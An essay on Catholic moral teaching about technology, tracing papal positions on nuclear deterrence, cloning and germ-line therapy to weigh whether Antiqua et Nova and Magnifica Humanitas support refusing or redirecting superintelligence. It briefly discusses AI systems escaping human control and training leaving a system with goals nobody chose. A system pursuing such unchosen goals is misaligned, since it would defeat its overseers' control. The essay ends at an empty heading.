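John Paul II (1982), in *Message to the General Assembly of the United Nations*, said that "in current conditions" people could still judge a deterrent based on balance morally acceptable, provided they treated it as a step towards progressive disarmament and never as an end in itself. He warned them not to settle for this minimum, which always carried a real danger of explosion. He also quoted Paul VI's observation that each side in a balance of power wants some margin of superiority for fear of being left at a disadvantage, and said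 that this turned the search for balance into an arms race.

The American bishops took the same approach in 1983, when they conditionally accepted nuclear deterrence. They never accepted the use of nuclear weapons, as 75 U.S. Catholic bishops reaffirmed fifteen years later, because of the "massive and indiscriminate destruction" the weapons would cause.

Nuclear disarmament did not advance far enough. According to *America* magazine, Bishop McElroy told a Vatican conference in November 2017 that Benedict XVI had lamented in 2008 how complacency, and even toleration of limited nuclear expansion, had become bound up with the ethic of deterrence. Francis (2017) went further at the same conference, saying in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium* that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession", was to be firmly condemned.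 He cited the catastrophic effects of any use and the risk of accidental detonation, and said that the weapons serve a mentality of fear and create a false sense of security.

Reporters disagreed about how much Francis had changed. Christiansen (2017) thought he had condemned the main elements of nuclear deterrence, whereas Arocho Esteves, in *Peace, dialogue held hostage by nuclear weapons threat, pope says*, wrote only that he "seemed to indicate" deterrence was no longer acceptable. Francis was clearer two years later in Hiroshima, where his address *Meeting for Peace* (2019) called possessing nuclear weapons immoral, just as using them is. AsiaNews' *Pope in Japan* (2019) reports that he added the words about possession to his prepared text.

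Changed facts, without any change of principle, explain much of the difference between John Paul II and Francis, but not all of it. John Paul II had tied his approval to current conditions and to progress on disarmament, so a later pope could withdraw it without contradicting him once that progress stalled. However, accidents and fear were already dangers in 1982, and John Paul II had mentioned both. Francis seems to have given them more weight. He did so only in speeches, but Leo XIV has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, commenting on the treaty banning nuclear weapons in paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

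Francis had welcomed the United Nations vote for that treaty in his 2017 address. He said it closed a legal gap, because international conventions already prohibited chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster bombs. Leo wants to add lethal autonomous weapons to the list of prohibited weapons, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*.

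### When the Church condemns late

In paragraphs 176 and 177 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV admits that the Church was late to condemn slavery. A practice can therefore be wrong before the Church condemns it, which matters for AI because the encyclical stops short of refusing the technology. A Catholic who works on superintelligence might argue that the project must be permissible because the popes know about it and have not forbidden it, but slaveholders could once have argued the same about slavery.

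But the admission does not show that superintelligence is wrong either. Popes have also been slow to approve things, as a comparison of Pius IX's *Syllabus* with Francis's thanks for modern inventions shows. Someone who says that the Church was late on slavery and must therefore be late on superintelligence is assuming that superintelligence is wrong, which is the point in dispute. The cases also differ because enslaved people could tell anyone willing to listen what was being done to them, while nobody has yet seen what a superintelligent system would do.

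The Church's conditional approval of nuclear deterrence is a more useful warning. John Paul II made that approval depend on progress toward disarmament, but he set no deadline for progress and named nobody to judge it. Thirty-five years passed before a pope condemned possession so plainly. Conditional approval of frontier AI could likewise continue whether or not its conditions are met, unless the people who give it say in advance what would count as failure and who decides.

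### Four criteria

Four considerations recur in these cases: whether the act is wrong in itself, whether the technology has a legitimate use, whether its harm is indiscriminate, and whether people can get what they want from it another way. No pope has set out this list, which is reconstructed from the cases.

| Technology | Wrong in itself? | Legitimate use? | Indiscriminate harm? | Alternatives? | Verdict |
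| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified crops | No | Yes, food and income | Partly, through ecosystems | Other crops and ways of farming | Redirect case by case |
| Fossil fuels | No | Yes, energy | Yes, through the climate | Renewables, not yet available everywhere | Phase out, with stopgaps |
| Germ-line therapy | Only where it involves in vitro fertilization | Yes, curing inherited disease | Limited to descendants | Somatic therapy, for some patients | Refuse for now |
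| Human cloning | Yes | No, since no purpose justifies the act | No | Adult stem cells, for the medical aim | Refuse, whatever the results |
| Nuclear weapons | Use is; possession is harder to classify | Deterrence, which popes no longer accept | Yes | Negotiated disarmament | Tolerate, later condemn |

Some criteria count more than others. The Church refuses a technology that involves an act wrong in itself, such as cloning, even if the harm reaches very few people. Widespread harm alone does not require immediate refusal while people still need the technology for something good, as they do with fossil fuels. The Church refuses nuclear weapons because they threaten widespread harm and have lost the one use that popes had been willing to tolerate.

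Alternatives affect when people give up a technology more than whether Catholic teaching rejects it. They determine how quickly people can give up coal, and they make cloning easier to refuse, but the Congregation would have refused cloning even without them.

The table's entry on possessing nuclear weapons is the least certain. Francis calls possession immoral, but his reasons concern effects, accidents and fear. These depend on facts about the world, unlike the Congregation's main reason against cloning.

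### Superintelligence beside the refused cases

Superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons in its reach, because it would affect everyone, including citizens of countries that had refused to build it. The resemblance may not extend to harm. A nuclear bomb dropped on a city kills indiscriminately when it works as designed, while a superintelligent system that worked as designed might help a very large number of people, though whether it would harm them is disputed.

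The two look far apart on legitimate use. By definition, superintelligence could do medical research and engineering, both of which Francis welcomes. An opponent of superintelligence could reply that people can only use a system if someone is able to direct and stop it, and that any good done by a system nobody could control would be luck. This is a serious objection, but it depends on the prediction that nobody could control superintelligence, and experts disagree about that.

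The nuclear case also shows that popes can condemn one use of a technology without condemning others. At Hiroshima, Francis condemned the use of atomic energy "for purposes of war" but did not object to power stations. A country can give up its bombs and keep its reactors because they are different objects. The uses of a general AI system are harder to separate, since the model that designs a vaccine might also design a pathogen. A more workable rule would distinguish between kinds of system and permit narrow tools.

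Narrow tools are enough for marking tumours on scans. They would not be enough for cures that only a superintelligent system could find, and nobody knows how many such cures there are. Governments that want superintelligence mainly because a rival might get it first have a different alternative, which is to negotiate the kind of reductions John Paul II recommended for weapons: balanced, simultaneous and under international control.

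The least settled criterion is whether building superintelligence would be wrong in itself. The main reasons against cloning do not apply, because training a model neither conceives a child nor destroys an embryo. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's rule in paragraph 30, that the mere probability of killing a human person justifies an absolute prohibition, does not help either, because the Vatican denies that AI can think. Paragraph 27, on genetic enhancement, is more relevant. There the Congregation objects that people who try to create a new type of human being are trying to take the place of their Creator. But the objection concerns changes to human beings, and anyone who applies it to machines has to argue for that extension.

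Germ-line therapy is probably the nearest precedent. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith ruled it out without waiting for proof of harm, because the risks were considerable, not fully controllable, and liable to fall on people who had not chosen them. If the risks of superintelligence are similar in all three respects, the ruling gives Catholics a model for a conditional ban. The Congregation refused even though curing an inherited disease would have benefited the same people it put at risk, so developers could not set the precedent aside just by showing that superintelligence would do the same. A patient may accept a dangerous treatment, but no company can accept a danger on behalf of everyone alive. The ban would be conditional because the Congregation limited its judgement to "the present state of research". By the same reasoning, developers could build superintelligence once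 they had the risks under control.

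## How Pope Francis and Antiqua et Nova applied the critique to AI

Between October 2023 and January 2025, Francis and two of his departments applied the critique of the technocratic paradigm to AI in four texts. They asked for a treaty, a ban on the use of autonomous weapons, and human control over important decisions. They did not ask anyone to stop building more capable systems, although the Vatican could have refused advanced AI for the time being, as it did germ-line therapy. The word "superintelligence" appears only once in the four texts.

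### One sentence in a text on the climate

Francis discusses AI in only one sentence of *Laudate Deum*. In paragraph 21, he writes that AI and other recent innovations "start with the notion of a human being with no limits", whose abilities technology can expand indefinitely. "In this way," he continues, "the technocratic paradigm monstrously feeds upon itself." He doesn't explain the image, but he probably means that people who believe human ability has no limit build machines to extend it, and that each machine that works strengthens that belief and helps them build the next. A laboratory that used its latest AI model to design a stronger one would be a literal example.

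In paragraph 22, Francis grants that lithium and silicon are limited, but thinks the greater problem is an obsession with increasing human power "beyond anything imaginable". Wanting superintelligence in order to remove every limit on what people can do closely fits that description. In paragraph 28, he asks readers to rethink human power, "its meaning and its limits", and repeats the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov's joke about an age so advanced that it was the last one.

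Francis proposes no rule about AI here, since the exhortation's practical proposals concern the climate. His worry in these paragraphs is that some people will have too much power, which is a different problem from a machine that nobody could control. He came closer to the second problem in his next two texts.

### The message for the World Day of Peace

Two months later, Francis devoted a whole message to AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023). He describes AI as a "galaxy of different realities", each able to imitate only some functions of human intelligence. He argues that a system's effects on people depend on its design, its owners' aims and where they use it, so he refuses to presume that AI will benefit humanity.

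In section 4, Francis connects the technocratic paradigm with the loss of a "sense of limit". He warns that when people try to overcome every limit through technology, out of a desire to control everything, "we risk losing control over ourselves". This adds to *Laudate Deum* the suggestion that pursuing power can leave people powerless. But his claim is more about character than engineering. He means that people who cannot accept being mortal creatures lose their freedom, and he does not describe how a machine might escape its operators.

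Francis's rules cover every stage of an AI system's development and use. He wants developers to consider ethics from the start of research. Because he doesn't think their good intentions are enough, he also wants official bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected. He wants new technologies evaluated by the criteria of human dignity and fraternity "before they are employed". For weapons, he asks for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight".

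In section 8, Francis urges nations to adopt "a binding international treaty that regulates the development and use of artificial intelligence". Because it would cover development as well as use, such a treaty could restrict what companies build and forbid some systems altogether. He doesn't name any systems it should forbid, however, and he wants it to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm.

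Catholic News Service's *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says* (2023) quotes Cardinal Michael Czerny, who presented the message to reporters, as saying that AI, like any other human product, is "acceptable if" it serves the common good, protects the value of the person and promotes fundamental rights. This acceptance is conditional, like the American bishops' acceptance of nuclear deterrence.

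### The address to the G7

On 14 June 2024 Francis spoke to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. He read only part of the speech because of time limits, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, but the full text went into the official record.

In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Francis distinguishes choosing from deciding. A machine can choose among options by applying fixed criteria or statistics. A decision also requires practical wisdom about what is worth doing, and Francis reserves that for people. His example is a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. It estimates the chance of another crime from data that can include the prisoner's ethnic origin, credit rating, and even an unpaid parking fine from years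 ago. Francis objects that the machine cannot take into account people's ability to change and to surprise those who judge them. He concludes that people must keep "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make, because human dignity depends on it.

Six months earlier, Francis had asked only for oversight of autonomous weapons. He now called on governments to reconsider developing and using lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". His reason applies however accurate the weapons become: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." This is the clearest refusal in his texts on AI, and it concerns what people let a machine do rather than how intelligent the machine is.

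Francis also predicted that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers", and that programs would probably soon communicate with one another to improve their performance. An opponent of superintelligence could combine this prediction with his rule about human control to argue that people should not build systems they cannot control. Francis does not make this argument himself, and it has a gap, because he demands "proper" control and predicts only the loss of full control. A hospital director properly controls a ward without controlling everything the nurses do. The opponent would have to show that even proper control of superintelligence would be impossible.

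Francis concluded that politicians must create the conditions for using AI well. He warned that AI could strengthen the technocratic paradigm by limiting people's view of the world to what they can express in numbers. But he also called AI a "powerful and indispensable" tool and wanted people to make it "a bulwark" against the paradigm, though he didn't say how. His view that AI is indispensable is hard to reconcile with refusing it altogether, but he was speaking of AI in general, not superintelligence.

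### What Antiqua et Nova adds about superintelligence and control

*Antiqua et Nova*, the note that two Vatican dicasteries published in January 2025, quotes both of these texts repeatedly. In paragraph 9, it reports that some people fear the prospect of AGI and superintelligence and others welcome it, without saying whether anyone should pursue them. A footnote criticizes two philosophies for treating the body as an obstacle: transhumanism, the hope that technology will free people from their biological limits, and posthumanism, the expectation that it will change them into something no longer human. That objection does not apply to an engineer who holds neither view and wants a superintelligent system only for battery research.

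Antiqua et Nova comes closer to the engineering problem in paragraph 45. It says that as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". It asks how to ensure that such systems work for people and not against them, which is roughly what AI researchers call the alignment problem. The surrounding paragraphs mostly answer that identifiable people must remain responsible at every stage. That would help a court assign blame for a disaster, but it might not prevent one. Antiqua et Nova also assumes that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". Researchers who fear superintelligence often dispute this, because training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose.

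### Concentrated power

Paragraph 53 of *Antiqua et Nova* calls it a serious ethical problem that "a few powerful companies" have so much control over the most widely used AI. No single person can oversee the vast datasets involved, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable and easier for a company to use AI to steer public opinion for its own benefit.

*Antiqua et Nova* introduces the technocratic paradigm in paragraph 54 and describes it as the view that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. This definition is narrower than Francis's account in *Laudato Si'*, where control and profit matter as much as faith in technical solutions. It applies well to someone who expects superintelligence to end war, poverty and disease by itself, but less well to a company that only wants to beat its rivals.

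In paragraph 68, on work, *Antiqua et Nova* recovers some of the broader meaning. It says that if AI replaces workers and human labor loses its economic value, the "logical consequence of the technocratic paradigm" would be a world in which "the cost of humanity must be cut". Superintelligence would make that consequence far more likely. But the document responds by repeating Francis's hope that AI can become a bulwark against the paradigm. Paragraph 70 also quotes his statement in *Laudato Si'* that the goal "should not be that technological progress increasingly replaces human work".

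That statement may be the most awkward in the note for a company racing to build superintelligence, because it addresses people's aims as well as how they use what they have built. A company trying to build a system that could do everyone's job would be pursuing the goal Francis rejected. But it could meet the objection by changing its goal, so the passage supports redirection more clearly than refusal.

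### Existential risk

Antiqua et Nova discusses existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival, in its section on war. In paragraph 101, the dicasteries reason that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers therefore fear technology that could act in ways that threaten whole regions or even humanity. They write that this danger "demands serious attention".

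They approach the subject through weapons, which leaves out much of what worries those researchers. A superintelligent system that ran power grids and laboratories in pursuit of a badly chosen goal could do enormous damage even if no one had meant it for war.

In its next paragraph, *Antiqua et Nova* calls the risks from AI itself "theoretical" and says the "more immediate and pressing concern" is how malicious people might misuse the technology. A Catholic may dispute this ranking because it is a judgment about facts.

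Antiqua et Nova offers opponents of superintelligence their strongest support in paragraph 103, which says that to keep humanity from destroying itself, people must clearly oppose "all applications of technology that inherently threaten human life and dignity". An opponent could argue that superintelligence inherently threatens human life, so people must oppose it. But "inherently" requires a threat that comes from the technology itself, whoever owns it and whatever they intend. Superintelligence might meet that condition if nobody could ever control it, but the note does not say so. The note also refers to "applications", whereas superintelligence would be a general capability with many applications, some of them harmless.

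### Idolatry

The dicasteries return to AGI in paragraph 104, near the end of the note, where they discuss people's relationship with God. They observe that some scientists and futurists expect unimaginable advances from AGI, and that people who have lost touch with the transcendent may look to AI for meaning. In 105, they call it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) highlights this part of the note.

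Antiqua et Nova suggests that AI could tempt people more than the idols of the Bible did, because it at least seems to speak. It warns against treating AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which people might share their existence and responsibilities. When people do this, it says, "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself", which becomes enslaved to its own work. Paragraph 106 adds that people must never overvalue AI.

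Unlike worries about misuse, the objection from idolatry would still apply if a superintelligent system were proven safe. People might be more inclined to worship the system if it were reliable and kind. The objection therefore seems able to support permanent renunciation, but idolatry is something people do, and they can do it with much weaker machines, as when a lonely man treats a chatbot as his god. People can also use a superintelligent system without idolatry, for example to design a catalyst.

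*Antiqua et Nova* cites Exodus 20:4, which forbids making idols as well as worshipping them. This would give an opponent a good argument against the developers who intend to make a godlike being, but not against everyone else who might build the same machine.

### What the note tells people to do

*Antiqua et Nova* does not tell anyone not to build superintelligence. The dicasteries give dignity and the common good as their criteria, and several of their firmest statements concern particular uses:

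| Paragraph | The dicasteries' wording | What it governs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | The Church objects especially to applications that "threaten the sanctity of life" or human dignity | Technology in general |
| 43 | Dignity is a criterion "for developers, owners, operators, and regulators" | "Every application" of AI |
| 74 | Decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI" | Medical care |
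| 75 | Allocating care mainly by economic measures "must be rejected" | Access to treatment |
| 100 | Francis called for "a prohibition on their use" | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| 110 | People must know how to "evaluate individual applications of AI in particular contexts" | AI in general |

Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 110 that applications should be evaluated to determine whether the "use" of AI promotes human dignity, the human vocation and the common good. Francis evaluated genetic modification the same way, crop by crop. This method can lead to firm refusals, as it does for letting machines decide who receives medical treatment, but someone must first identify the application.

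The method suits a hospital's scheduling program better than it suits superintelligence. In the same paragraph, Antiqua et Nova concedes that people cannot always predict the effects of AI from the start, and recommends "appropriate responses" as its social impacts become clearer. A hospital can replace a program that treats patients unfairly, but superintelligence might do harm that no later response could undo. In paragraph 50, the document also quotes Francis's demand that people evaluate technologies before using them. That fits superintelligence better, but the document doesn't explain how to evaluate a system that does not yet exist.

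None of this permits developers to put off moral questions until after a product is on sale, because the dicasteries address the criterion of dignity to developers, among others. If no use of a proposed system could meet that criterion, a developer would have no good reason to build it. It would be very hard to show that no use of superintelligence could meet it, since those uses would include medical research.

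### How readers have understood the note

Some Catholic readers take the note mainly as a reminder that AI is a tool. In *AI*, published in the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) finds the name "artificial intelligence" misleading because the machine performs tasks and does not think. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Antiqua et Nova* likewise treats AI as something people can use for good or evil, like almost every technology. This reading agrees with paragraph 40 of the note but gives too little weight to paragraph 41, where the dicasteries say that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners and regulators.

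David Delaney, a Catholic deacon and theologian, argues in Catholic World Report's *AI, the Technocratic Paradigm, and Integral Human Fulfillment* that the technocratic paradigm is the key to the whole of *Antiqua et Nova*, and that AI's greatest danger is that it will speed up the damage the paradigm already does. He thinks the paradigm blinds people to their need for God and so leaves them unable to find their way out of it. This is persuasive as an account of Francis's pontificate but a little strong as a reading of the note, which names the paradigm in only four of its 117 paragraphs (54, 68, 75 and 97).

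Delaney also says that the note does not advocate "a Luddite rejection" of AI and recognizes that humanity has already "opened Pandora's box". The first point is right, but the image of Pandora's box is his own. It fits the AI systems people already use, but this does not mean that people must go on to build superintelligence. Anyone who claimed that they must would be relying on the "alleged necessity" that Francis criticized in *Laudato Si'*.

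In Commonweal, Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University worries less about AGI than about machines that imitate caring people. He thinks Antiqua et Nova convincingly casts doubt on truly human-level AGI but underrates how good this imitation will soon be. However, he treats the note's claim about what machines are as a forecast of what they will be able to do. The note says that AGI would still not think as humans do, but it does not predict that AGI will fail to arrive, and paragraph 102 calls AI's future capabilities "unpredictable". Banchoff also hopes for partnerships between humans and AI, although he reads the note as leaving no room for machines as true partners.

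Delaney's main remedy is a sounder understanding of the human person. The social ethicist Alexander Filipović (2025), of the University of Vienna, thinks the note already describes the person well but neglects politics. He complains that the dicasteries don't address the global regulation of AI, even in the passages on war, and that they worry about a few powerful companies without saying how to make AI a public good. He has a point, since the dicasteries repeatedly quote Francis's peace message but leave out its call for a binding treaty. In this respect the note asks less of governments than Francis had a year earlier, though it does call for regulation and accountability.

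Filipović also questions the sharp line the note draws between the human and the technical. He argues that people have always used tools to reach the truth, and that their relationships with machines change how they see themselves. If he is right, the dicasteries cannot protect what is human just by separating it from technology, and would also have to say which relationships with machines are good.

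Before Leo's encyclical, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* that the Vatican had so far put little emphasis on the catastrophic risks of the race to replace people. He finds more emphasis on those risks in *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, a March 2026 document from the International Theological Commission, which advises the pope. The commission warned that AGI could have profound consequences "that risk escaping human control", though only where people deliberately weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence.

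Catholic Outlook's essay *Almost a Blasphemy* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same document. It argues that the danger is that people might come to believe machines can or should replace humanity, not that machines might really do so. The essay finds a concern with who holds power in both Vatican documents, which fits paragraph 53 of *Antiqua et Nova* well. But in paragraph 101 the dicasteries also say that a threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention. If that threat is real, correcting people's beliefs about human worth will not be enough to remove it.

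## What Magnifica Humanitas means by disarming AI

Alexander Filipović had complained that *Antiqua et Nova* described the human person well but neglected politics. Sixteen months after that note, Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical that pays much more attention to who controls AI. He asks people to "disarm" AI, and in paragraph 110, where he defines the word, he says that this "does not mean rejecting technology".

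### Private power

Leo restates the technocratic paradigm in paragraphs 92 to 96. Like Francis, he blames a way of reasoning rather than technology itself. In paragraph 4 of the Vatican's English text, he denies that technology is "in itself" a force hostile to humanity and says it has greatly improved people's lives.

Leo's main addition concerns private control of data, platforms and computing power. He leads up to it in paragraph 5, where he quotes Francis on the dominance that knowledge and money give some people. Leo observes that states used to guide most innovation, whereas the main drivers of development are now private and often transnational, with more resources than many governments. He thinks this makes technological power harder to direct toward the common good.

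The passage Leo quotes from Francis begins its list of powers with nuclear energy. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so a treaty between governments could cover everyone who had them, but a treaty on AI would also have to bind companies that operate in dozens of countries. The three things Leo names also reinforce one another. A company with a popular platform can collect data from its users, train a model on the data if it has enough computing power, and then offer the model to the same users. A newcomer with a better idea might have to rent computers from a company it hoped to compete with.

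Governments still have some power over AI companies, which they tax, buy from and regulate. Leo says only that private power is harder to govern, which is difficult to deny. But this supports redirecting AI development more than refusing superintelligence, since a public laboratory could build the same system.

### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo opens the encyclical with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city where God and humanity live together. He explains the choice in paragraphs 7 to 10 through two biblical stories.

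In Genesis, people settled on a plain start building a city and a tower to the heavens because they want to become famous and are afraid of being scattered. Leo describes their project as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". He objects to their pride, their belief that they need nobody else, and their preference for uniformity over real community. He applies the same criticism to any grand effort that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency".

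The other story comes from the Book of Nehemiah. Nehemiah, a Jew who serves the king of Persia, hears that Jerusalem is still in ruins after the exile. He prays, asks the king for permission to go, and inspects the damage in silence. Then he calls the families together, gives each a section of the wall to rebuild, and listens to their concerns. Leo stresses that the city recovers through everyone's work and that Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above".

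People build something in both stories, so Leo asks people to consider how they build, with whom and for what purpose. He says the main choice is not a "yes" or "no" to technology. The encyclical's third chapter, on AI, ends under the heading "Two cities and two loves", which recalls Augustine's claim that love of self made one city and love of God another. Leo belongs to the Augustinian order, and the idea fits his reading of Babel, in which the builders' motives matter more than the tower's height.

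This all favors redirection, but the stories leave more room for refusal than Leo's conclusion suggests. In Genesis, the builders abandon their city without being offered a better plan for the tower. Leo also speaks of the *main* choice, so people may still have to accept or reject particular projects. Nehemiah's conduct also sets a demanding standard, because he sought permission and studied the site before work began, whereas an AI company can start training a more powerful model without asking the people it will affect. A lawmaker could turn these details into a rule about licenses or inspections, though Leo does not.

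### The definition in paragraph 110

Leo writes in paragraph 110 that the expression "to disarm" is close to his heart. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, counts five ways he uses it in the encyclical, in contexts as different as algorithms and the peace of the risen Christ. Two of the five are in paragraph 110.

Disarming AI first means freeing it "from the mentality of 'armed' competition". Leo says this competition is no longer only military and now includes the race to build ever more powerful algorithms in order to dominate markets or other countries. This is the closest he comes to criticizing the pursuit of superintelligence, since such a race would lead there if it went on long enough and the engineering worked. But he objects to the competitors' mentality and sets no limit on how powerful an algorithm may become.

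Leo also says that disarming means "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Engineers may know best how a model works, and governments should consult them, but that knowledge does not by itself entitle engineers to decide for everyone else what kind of AI the world will have. In the same way, a surgeon who knows how to perform an operation still needs the patient's consent.

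The same reasoning applies to a superintelligent system. Under Leo's principle, planning better than any cabinet would not give a machine the right to run the country, just as ability does not give that right to the machine's owners. The principle is a good reason not to hand government over to a machine, but it would allow people to build one as an adviser.

Magnifica Humanitas says that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology", so the paragraph is not a demand to abolish AI. This leaves open whether people may refuse one kind of AI, since a person can reject a particular technology without rejecting technology as a whole, as Francis did with nuclear weapons. Still, Leo does not tell readers here to refuse the most powerful systems, though he would have had every reason to do so if that was what he wanted.

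Leo also asks people to free AI from monopoly control, and he says that regulation alone will not be enough. In paragraph 5, he calls for regulatory tools that can curb the distorting effects of technological power, but adds that the issue "is not limited to regulation". He agrees with Francis, who warned in *Laudato Si'* that people in a corrupt culture treat laws as obstacles. For example, a company can obey every rule on testing and still believe that whoever builds the strongest model deserves to decide what happens next.

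### Weapons, reactors and walls

When Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026, he said he knew "disarmed" was a strong word and had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He compared disarming AI with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, and said that every great technical power needs moral discernment and "public control".

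The comparison with nuclear disarmament could mislead people, because countries disarm their nuclear arsenals by dismantling the warheads, while Leo expects AI to remain in use. He uses "disarm" in the sense of police disarming a man by taking away his gun. He wants people to free AI from the habits of thought that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". In the next sentence he compares AI to nuclear energy, which he says must serve everyone.

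Leo's comparison of AI to nuclear energy is imperfect because a country can scrap its bombs and keep its reactors, but nobody can separate the harmful and useful parts of a general AI system so neatly. If a superintelligent system were dangerous no matter who owned it, it would be more like a warhead than a reactor, and disarming it would mean not building it. Leo does not draw this conclusion, and his nuclear energy comparison comes from a speech, which carries less weight than paragraph 110.

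"Disarming, however, is not enough," Leo went on. "We must build." His example was rebuilding after a flood, though a developer could quote the line as encouragement. In 2017, when he was in Peru, torrential rain buried many families' homes in mud. He said he learned there that rebuilding means repairing bonds and restoring trust as well as replacing what people have lost. He then told his audience not to fear AI, adding that Saint Paul does not fear the building site either, but warns against building without solid foundations.

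### What disarming would require

Leo's definition implies roughly what the people who make and govern AI would have to do, although it contains no list of duties and he says in the speech that the Church has no technical answers.

To disarm, a company would have to stop treating a rival's progress as a sufficient reason to push ahead itself. If a competitor announced a stronger model and managers proposed skipping a month of safety tests to catch up, the company would finish the tests. It would also say in advance which results would make it stop training a model, and let outsiders check whether it kept its word. Because technical power gives it no right to govern, it would need to give the people its systems affect some influence over what it builds, and a survey of paying customers would hardly be enough.

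Companies usually reply that if they slow down alone, a less careful competitor will win. This is partly right, since the race would continue without them and their customers might move to another supplier. But the argument justifies keeping pace only while competitors are unrestrained, and it is no reason to oppose rules that would bind every company equally, because those rules would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

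Governments also compete over AI, so disarming applies to them too. A minister who pays for a larger model mainly to stay ahead of another country has the mentality that Leo describes. The minister might answer that the other country is a real threat, and could find some support in Leo's own example of Nehemiah. In Nehemiah 4, the builders work with one hand and hold a weapon in the other because their neighbors have threatened to attack. Leo says only that Nehemiah "addressed any opposition".

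Leo's two main requests, to end the AI race and to end monopoly, also conflict in practice. The usual remedy for monopoly is more competition, so a government that broke up the largest AI company might create three that raced one another. Merging every laboratory into one international project would end the race but create the largest monopoly of all, with a single technology and a single direction, as at Babel. The building of Nehemiah's wall suggests a compromise in which many groups do separate parts of a common task under rules they have all discussed. Governments could open computing power to universities and smaller countries, require companies to share safety research, and limit how fast anyone may advance. Leo does not propose these measures in paragraph 110, but they would satisfy both requests better than competition law alone.

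A treaty could deal with the problem that nobody wants to slow down first. It would have to cover both the development of powerful systems and their use in war, and bind private companies through the states where they operate. Each side would need inspectors it trusted, because a country that suspected cheating would start racing again. Francis had already asked for a treaty on the development and use of AI. Leo's definition adds a reason to limit capability, since a treaty that regulated only finished products would not stop the competition for ever more powerful algorithms. Even so, the signatories could meet that definition without renouncing superintelligence, provided they stopped competing for it and no small group controlled it.

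### A slower pace of adoption

In paragraph 106, Leo speaks of a slower pace in adopting AI. Adopting a technology means putting it to use, which is different from developing it. A school that waits two years before giving its pupils a chatbot has slowed adoption, but the company that makes the chatbot may have trained several stronger models in the meantime.

Paragraph 106 alone is not enough to support a pause on superintelligence, because the danger that worries campaigners could arise while a system is still in the laboratory, before any school or hospital could decline to use it. Slower adoption would slow development somewhat, since companies pay for new models partly with revenue from existing ones, but the effect would be weak if investors were willing to wait longer for returns.

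A laboratory that uses its own model to write code and plan experiments for the next one is both adopting and developing AI, so the distinction between the two does not hold there. If slower adoption is wise in a hospital, the laboratory would have to explain why it does not need the same caution. Leo does not apply the paragraph to laboratories, but doing so stays close to his wording and would restrain the kind of development that could accelerate fastest.

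### Which way the encyclical leans

Leo does not discuss superintelligence or artificial general intelligence anywhere in the encyclical's 245 paragraphs. He also does not mention biological weapons, which are often among the top concerns of people who study catastrophic risks from AI. He may have wanted to avoid terms that would date quickly, or he may have thought the prospect too speculative for an encyclical. He neither permits nor forbids superintelligence, so readers have to apply what he says about AI in general, and his text gives some support to each side.

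| Subject | In favor of refusal | In favor of redirection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New technologies (4) | Their effects are "not yet fully predictable" | Technology is "a profoundly human reality" |
| The two stories (7 to 10) | The tower is a project people should not have begun | Nehemiah's city is a project worth joining |
| Speed (106) | A slower pace may be right | The slower pace concerns adoption |
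| Disarming (110) | People should leave the race for ever more powerful algorithms | Disarming "does not mean rejecting technology" |
| War | People must not entrust lethal decisions to AI | The objection covers one use of AI |

The entries on the right are stronger. Leo states most of them outright, while several on the left need an extra premise before they apply to superintelligence. For example, leaving the race means never building the system only if the sole reason anyone would build superintelligence is to dominate others. Unpredictable effects count in favor of refusal only if some of them might be grave and irreversible. The entry on war needs no extra premise, but it concerns what people let a machine do.

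The encyclical therefore leans clearly toward redirecting AI, though it firmly refuses one military use. Leo's actions suggest the same. According to the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro, Leo set up a commission on AI the day after he signed the encyclical, with members from seven Vatican institutions that take turns coordinating it. At the presentation he thanked Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and accepted his invitation "to walk together". Leo would probably not have done this if he were calling for an end to building frontier AI, although the meeting proves little by itself because popes also meet people whose work they oppose.

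Leo did, however, choose the word "disarm" over milder ones such as "govern" or "guide". He treats the present development of AI as already hostile, so companies cannot meet his demand by adding an ethics committee and otherwise going on as before. If they took paragraph 110 seriously, their most ambitious projects would probably slow down considerably, because much of the urgency comes from competition. Leo would get this slowdown without having asked for a pause, but it would last only as long as the companies' change in attitude.

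### First reactions

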